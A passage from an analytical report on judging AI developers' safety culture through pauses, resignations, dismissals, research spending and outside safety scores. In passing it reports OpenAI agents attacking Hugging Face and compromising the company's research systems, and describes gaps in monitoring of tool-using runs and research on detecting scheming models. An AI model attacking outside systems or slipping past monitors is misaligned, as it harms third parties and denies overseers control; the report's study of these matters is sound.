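The developers' reputations predicted some of this. Anthropic, with the best reputation, withheld a model, refused a powerful customer and delayed its training without an incident to prompt the delay. xAI, with one of the worst, launched without a safety report. Moonshot did better than its reputation suggested, and Google did worse on publishing its report. OpenAI is the hardest case to interpret, because many critics regarded it as less careful than Anthropic, yet it announced more pauses than any other developer and had more known incidents that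 called for one. Outsiders don't know how often the other developers had similar reasons to pause but carried on.

These are only about a dozen cases, from five companies, and several are closely related. Of the nine in which a developer gave something up, six happened between July and November 2026, when incidents, resignations and political attention put every company under pressure to look careful. The selection also favours the developers. Companies announce their pauses, often with an explanatory essay, but the public usually learns that a company launched despite an internal warning only if someone leaks it or something goes wrong.

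## What staff attitudes, resignations and dismissals reveal

When a company ignores an internal warning, outsiders most often learn of it from someone who works there. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. Employees also see things that no safety framework contains, such as how a manager reacts to a bad test result the week before a launch. Their behaviour is hard to interpret, though, because some stay despite thinking the work is extremely dangerous, and others leave for reasons that have little to do with their employer.

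### Surveys and petitions

Nobody has published a representative survey of staff at frontier developers about how dangerous they think AI is or how much priority their employer gives to safety. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that in 2024 the co-author of a report for the US government described the level of concern among staff at leading AI companies as "difficult to overstate". Accounts like this can establish that some staff are worried, but not what share.

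The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, is running an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft's AI division, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Anyone at the six companies can take part, so there is no fixed sample and no meaningful response rate. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't plan to compare companies, so outsiders won't be able to use the results to judge which developer has the better safety climate.

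Employers could run a much better survey, because they know exactly who works for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's framework mentioned surveying employees. But in the survey xAI described, staff forecast progress in AI rather than report whether their managers put safety before a launch.

The largest public expression of staff opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that employees of several developers published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing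 the Frontier*).

These are minimum numbers of people who agree, and they can't be converted into percentages of staff, because someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the statement. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, even though Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Some people dislike publicity, but others may have doubted that it was safe to agree publicly with their own bosses.

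### Staff who fear the technology and stay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon in a reply but did not resign himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe.

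This is not a contradiction, because Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer, and one person's resignation would barely change it. He may think the risk would be slightly higher if someone less worried had his job. He also has ordinary reasons to stay, such as his salary and colleagues he presumably likes.

An employee's estimate of the danger is weak evidence about the employer. A careless company might hire people who think AI is harmless, and a survey there would produce reassuringly low estimates. Hubinger's remarks about Anthropic's effort and its lack of a plan are more useful because they concern the company, though they are still the view of one senior employee.

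Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The Washington Times (2026) also quotes him as saying that staff at many developers "desperately want to slow down". If he is right, strong concern about safety is common among influential people at these companies, yet the companies are still moving fast. Joe Benton, a colleague of theirs, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and later left Anthropic himself.

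### OpenAI's departures and exit terms in 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) relays a same-day Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

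Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had announced his departure a couple of days earlier and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build very capable AI safely. Anyone who read only his farewell would have formed the opposite impression from the one Leike's gave.

At the time, former employees who criticized OpenAI still risked losing their vested shares under its exit terms. The terms may not have affected Sutskever's wording, but while they existed, a polite farewell from anyone was weak evidence of what that person thought of the company. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy. In a letter to OpenAI published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that the company required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same.

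In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed. The signatories asked developers to drop terms that ban criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, allow open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

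Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the letter's signatories gave few details of what was wrong. Confidentiality agreements would explain this, but so would having nothing specific to report. The letter is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's contracts than about its handling of risk.

Departures continued that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him describing people "individually giving up" and a "chilling effect" on those trying to publish research about the risks. OpenAI again said it was proud of its record. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left later that year and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons.

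Departures like these can make later surveys misleading. If, for example, 20 of the 30 people were worried about the company's direction and all 14 who left were among them, the worried share of the team would fall from 67% to 38%. A survey would then show a better safety climate even though nothing at the company had improved. Kokotajlo also warned that the people who remain tend to adopt the majority's idea of a reasonable view.

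### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but didn't explain what had happened. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig's complaint is much easier for an outsider to use as evidence, because it concerns a decision that anyone can follow.

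Coxon's resignation in September got far more attention. His posts drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres by then. The higher view count therefore does not make Coxon's warning more credible than Leike's.

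Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are locked in a race. If this is accurate, staff at the two companies have quite different attitudes, but the companies behave in much the same way.

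Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Coxon's statement that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

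Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. On 3 October he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit, and wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures get bigger as models become more capable.

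Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with overlapping safeguards so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he thinks new rules and laws will not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Unlike most resignation statements, Robinson's essay makes a prediction that outsiders can check. If he is right, OpenAI should keep having incidents, and they should get worse, as long as it relies on trial and error. OpenAI's latest training pause and cancelled launch may show some of the caution he wanted, but the pause followed a failure, which is the pattern he criticised. His comparison with nuclear power involves enforcement as well as culture, because inspectors can shut down American nuclear plants.

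### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack.

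OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

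The researchers gave their own accounts on 8 October:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never completed her request to remove it.
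- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

All three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press. In their letter, they warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

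Outsiders can't settle who is right, and both sides may be partly right. OpenAI could have found real breaches of its rules and still have punished the three more harshly because of their work. Even a very careful developer has to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, since careless handling of information could help someone steal a model. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches when no safety dispute was involved. Outsiders can also find out from METR what happens to its access, which is informative too.

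If employees know only that the company dismissed METR's main contact and won't explain why, they have good reason to be less frank with the next evaluator, whatever the true cause of the dismissal.

### How much a resignation should change an outsider's mind

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much one resignation is worth. Half of developers are careless. In a given year, someone publicly resigns over safety at 60% of the careless developers and 30% of the careful ones. After one such resignation, the chance that the developer is careless is

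(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%

It was 50% before, so the resignation matters but is far from proof. A year with no resignation lowers the chance to 36%.

That second figure depends on having enough people who might resign. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and some developers have very few of these people. If a safety team is a tenth of the size and each member is still as likely to resign, the yearly chance of a public resignation falls to about 9% at a careless developer and 3.5% at a careful one, so a year without one is almost no evidence that a developer is careful.

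Contracts and money can also discourage staff from speaking out. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, that dismissed staff could lose large future payouts, and that the company's reporting channels run through the legal team that would defend it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that employees have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves when everybody gains from a launch or a higher valuation. In two of the table's cases, contracts prevent three-quarters of public resignations.

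| Situation | Yearly chance of a public resignation, careless developer | Same, careful developer | Chance of carelessness after a resignation | Chance of carelessness after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Safety team a tenth of the size | 9% | 3.5% | 71% | 49% |
| Contracts silence staff at every developer | 15% | 7.5% | 67% | 48% |
| Contracts silence staff only at careless developers | 15% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

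In the last row, public resignations are more common at careful developers, because their staff are free to speak, so a year without any is a slight warning sign. An outsider who doesn't know what the contracts contain could easily conclude the opposite. A contract that punishes criticism is itself evidence about the developer.

The 60% and 30% figures are also debatable. A developer with a reputation for safety attracts people who care about it, and who may be more willing to resign on principle. If careful developers also lost someone publicly in 60% of years, a resignation would not be evidence of carelessness. Several resignations are weaker evidence when they have a common cause. Two independent ones would raise the chance of carelessness to 80%, but many of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 were reacting to the same events and talking to one another.

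What a departing employee reports can matter more than the departure itself, which is all the example counts. Leike accused OpenAI's leaders of putting products before safety, which is direct evidence about OpenAI. Coxon had seen no such compromise at Anthropic, so his resignation is better evidence about the pressure on the whole industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

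### Staff opinion and staff authority

Few employees can delay a launch, even if many want to. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior OpenAI employee as saying that Aleksander Mądry, who led the company's work on catastrophic risks until it reassigned him in 2024, was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's opinion, but if it was true, the views of OpenAI's other safety staff were a poor guide to what the company would release.

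Even very senior people may be unable to set the pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July petition. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki said in September he hoped the industry would slow down, while OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI had restricted some training that summer after its agents compromised its research systems. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found that the computing power moved to other work, and that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. Pachocki has more authority than almost anyone else at OpenAI, so a lack of authority can't be the only reason the company hasn't slowed down. Fear of falling behind rivals is a more likely reason.

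Staff objections have sometimes changed a decision, though not always for long. In 2019 Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for a deal with Microsoft. His first demand was that OpenAI keep a promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building very capable AI, and to help it instead. Altman agreed, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. The promise was still in the charter, but Microsoft could now prevent OpenAI from keeping an important part of it.

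The exit terms are a clearer success, since OpenAI dropped them after former employees and the press made them public. AIWI also reviewed six cases with named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI found that some change at the company followed each time. The changes were often modest. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after she objected to it blocking her AI ethics research, and her case contributed to the creation of a responsible AI unit. In another case, the product stayed on sale with updated safety features. Cases that changed nothing are also less likely to become well known.

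Staff at a frontier developer used their power most strongly in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back. Many of the employees who made the threat owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Staff can overrule a board when they act together, but they may use that power to protect the company from its overseers.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model after its researchers raised concerns, which is the kind of staff influence an outsider would hope to find. Those researchers were objecting to one model while managers were deciding whether to launch it. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were worried more broadly about the speed of the whole industry. Although they included some of the most senior people at their companies, they asked the US government for help.

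## What spending on safety research reveals

Staff who want a safer company need money, colleagues and computing power to make it safer. How much of these a developer gives to safety research looks like more objective evidence than a survey or a resignation letter. But developers publish little about it, and people who try to measure it disagree about what counts as safety research.

### Money and staff

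Reliable figures for money are the hardest to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's costs and 1–3% of its competitors'. It labels its cost breakdown as estimated, and Epoch AI's data can't confirm the safety share, so outsiders can't rely on that share. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind research fund worth $5–15 million a year, but its link leads to a third party's website, not Google's.

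Announced grants are easier to confirm. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, but that covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", so the full amount isn't a safety budget. A grant that is large for the researchers who receive it can also be tiny for a developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and 1% of that would be more than 1,000 times OpenAI's grant.

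The best-known count of safety staff is Olson's, from March 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises it as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined, and the definition greatly affects the total. Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate for OpenAI was only about 16. The company was smaller then, but he also counted only people who worked on long-term dangers.

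The developers could settle the matter by disclosing their own figures. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had, and of the five companies that returned its survey, only Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions.

### Published papers

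Papers are easier to count because they are public. The Future of Life Institute extended a list of papers that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for his project AI Lab Watch. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models that pursue the wrong goals. It leaves out research on hallucinations and the reports that accompany new models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
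|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other counts of safety papers differ. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by September 2024, while the Future of Life Institute lists 56 from the same companies for 2023 and 2024. The two counts cover somewhat different periods and use different inclusion rules. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a far broader definition, "safety and reliability". It counted 255 of the 1,272 generative AI papers that companies published between January 2020 and March 2025 as safety research, or 20%, compared with 14% for universities.

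Leading companies therefore appear to devote a fifth of their effort to safety if we count papers, but about a thirtieth if we count staff. The fifth is probably too high, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their work on more capable models secret, which raises safety's share of what they publish.

Papers also appear long after a company decides to pay for the research. OpenAI's best year in the table is 2024, the same year it closed its most prominent safety team.

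### The promise of 20%

Computing power may be the best measure, since researchers in every part of a developer compete for it. But developers disclose little about how they use it. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on computing resources.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced Sutskever and Leike's Superalignment team, which was to find a way to control very capable AI within four years. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", and further down the same page added "over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that 20% was "not a small amount".

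How much computing capacity OpenAI promised depends on how the promise is read. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", which makes the promise sound like a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire. To see how far the readings differ, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and this doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Total over four years | Share of OpenAI's capacity in year 4 |
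|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| A fifth of one year's 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The largest total under these readings is 15 times the smallest. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team itself didn't know which reading was right. One of Kahn's sources said the promise might even have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that reading, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

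Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, when Sutskever stopped working at the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

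These people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. A similar account from a team member, which OODA Loop reposted, may come from one of the same people. But Leike said publicly, when he resigned in May 2024, that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. In an April 2026 *New Yorker* article that Readwise reproduces, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

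Leike also told *The New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI therefore benefited as soon as it made the promise, and could put off the spending.

OpenAI dissolved the team within days of its two leaders leaving and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. It did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

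That summer OpenAI told US senators that it was still keeping the 20% commitment, which Altman described as covering safety work across the whole company. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also said that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20%, it could keep the promise without giving any more computing power to the problem it had promised to solve.

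### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

More researchers soon left. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left by August of that year, including John Schulman, a co-founder. OpenAI continued its safety research, however. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, it reported several teams doing technical safety research under Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, but gave no staff numbers. Their projects include detecting models that scheme against their developers and automating alignment research, which was the Superalignment team's main goal. In its August 2026 statement on slowing development, OpenAI said it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research", but did not give a figure.

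The original four-year deadline is July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it did not yet know how to keep AI safe up to the point where AI fully automates its own improvement. More computing power might not have solved the problem by then, but OpenAI had treated it as essential in its announcement.

### Why a large budget may not change conduct

Safety research often makes products better, so a developer that cares only about sales will pay for some of it. Training with human feedback was one of the three pillars of OpenAI's alignment research before 2023, and it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use.

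In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as truthfulness, with the models' general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. If the correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability is 0.9, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety score. A developer could then raise its model's safety score just by building a bigger model, and present that as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and propose defining safety research as work on goals that can be separated from general improvements in capability.

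Such research can still be useful despite the close correlation, because a model that gives fewer false answers is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But competition already pushes developers towards improvements of this kind, so funding them is weak evidence of how a developer will act when safety reduces its sales. Funding research on preventing the theft of model weights, or on catching a model that deceives its testers, is stronger evidence because customers rarely notice the results.

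Even excellent safety research may have no influence on a launch. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman assured OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Around the same time, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. In both cases, the company had already paid people to do reviews. Google DeepMind has published 40 safety papers, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release there independently of the executives.

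Developers can also leave some of their safety findings unused. OpenAI knew how to monitor its models' reasoning and actions before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Starting with the most dangerous work is sensible, but an outsider who had read OpenAI's monitoring research would probably have overestimated how much of it the company was using.

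A developer can also cut a safety team's budget quickly, because it can move computing power between projects within a week. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

### What sustained spending is good for

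Faking concern for safety costs a developer much more over five years than over one month. Years of spending on safety research are an instalment cost, a type of costly signal, and a company that wants only good publicity has to keep paying. It also has to employ researchers who may object, as Leike did, when it ignores their work.

Spending on safety research also buys expertise. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks, which would have been very difficult for a company with no monitoring experience. It also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure computing environments before other research. The spending did not prevent the incident, but it probably improved the response.

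Published results are useful even if the company that paid for them behaves badly. OpenAI has released its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and rivals or regulators can run them on other models. A paper can therefore be useful to others without being much evidence about its publisher.

These figures are of limited use in predicting conduct. xAI has no papers on the list, and it was late with both its safety framework and its report on Grok 4. Among developers that do publish, the number of papers predicts little. Google DeepMind has published more than OpenAI, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report, while OpenAI has announced more pauses than any other developer. Anthropic has published the most and still dropped its pause commitment. A lack of published research is a warning sign, but it can mislead, since Z.ai has a safety team and no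 papers on the list. An outsider should not infer much from the difference between 28 papers and 46.

### A minimum share of computing power

The most informative figure would be a minimum share of research computing that a developer reserves for safety, publishes every quarter, lets an outsider audit and cannot easily cut. The Superalignment case shows that the share should apply to the computing power the company has in that quarter, because a fixed amount soon becomes trivial at a growing company. It also shows that product safety and routine monitoring should be reported separately, so that the company can't fill the quota with work it would have to do anyway. Publishing the number of requests from safety teams that the company refused would also help.

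OpenAI evidently has the data, since it could report weekly changes in its chip use. Auditors are becoming available too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Auditors with similar access could check a sample of the projects the company classes as safety research. The developer could make the minimum hard to reverse by giving an outside body a veto over any cut, or by promising a year's notice of one.

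A quota would have drawbacks. Some safety research needs clever people more than chips, and a team that has to use up its allocation may waste it on pointless experiments. A quota would also give the researchers no power over a launch. But it would let outsiders see what a developer does when computing power is scarce. If OpenAI had published a minimum, they could have checked whether its safety teams kept their chips during the shortage that followed Astra's release.

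## How outside assessors score culture and commitments

Few people have time to read a dozen safety frameworks and follow every resignation, delay and research budget, so many rely on scores from outside assessors. A score helps predict a developer's conduct only if the assessors measured something that affects conduct. Two of the main assessments measured quite different things.

### The AI Safety Index

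The Future of Life Institute now publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. It thinks competition may reward companies for neglecting safety, and it wants to offset this with reputational pressure, that is, by raising R in the condition qF + R ≥ G.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used public material, such as research papers and the documents that accompany new models, and a survey it sent to the companies. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The table gives the overall results and the grades for the two domains closest to commitments and culture.

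| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
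| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Each expert decides how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators, and no formula turns them into a grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the seven experts agreed. If all seven graded every company, one expert who marked a company a full letter lower in every domain would reduce its score by about 0.14. That could easily reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but it would not drop OpenAI below Google DeepMind.

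The experts' outlook on AI probably affects how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. David Krueger, one of the seven, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and a panel less worried about AI might have given every company higher marks.

Anthropic got a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it dropped its pause commitment in between. The institute criticised the change and asked Anthropic to reverse it. But safety frameworks are only one of the six domains graded, and Anthropic may have improved in others. So someone who mainly wants to know whether a developer will stop when its safeguards are not ready could learn little from the overall grade.

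The institute says the experts' ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. The ratings can therefore help an outsider predict how the companies will behave in China under present rules, but they reveal little about the companies' culture.

The experts also considered companies' past behaviour. The institute concludes that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for safety practice. Using past behaviour probably improves the grades, but a fair test of the index can use only what companies did after 3 June, because the experts already knew about much of the earlier conduct.

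### Scoring what a safety framework says about culture

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored 12 companies' frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judging only what the companies had written. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

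Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The marks are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with practices that other industries took decades to develop. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 individual scores, so readers can dispute a judgement, which they can't do with the index's confidential grades. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

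Three of the 65 criteria concern risk culture: what leaders say about risk, whether risk awareness is part of daily work, and whether staff can speak up. The table shows the basis for some of the scores on the last two criteria.

| Criterion | Company | Score | What the framework says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness in daily work | NVIDIA | 75% | Interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and regular safety drills |
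| Risk awareness in daily work | xAI | 50% | The company may survey employees about future developments in AI |
| Risk awareness in daily work | Anthropic | 50% | Compulsory information security training at intervals |
| Speaking up | Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and limits on contracts that stop people criticising the company |
| Speaking up | xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats |
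| Speaking up | OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise not to retaliate |

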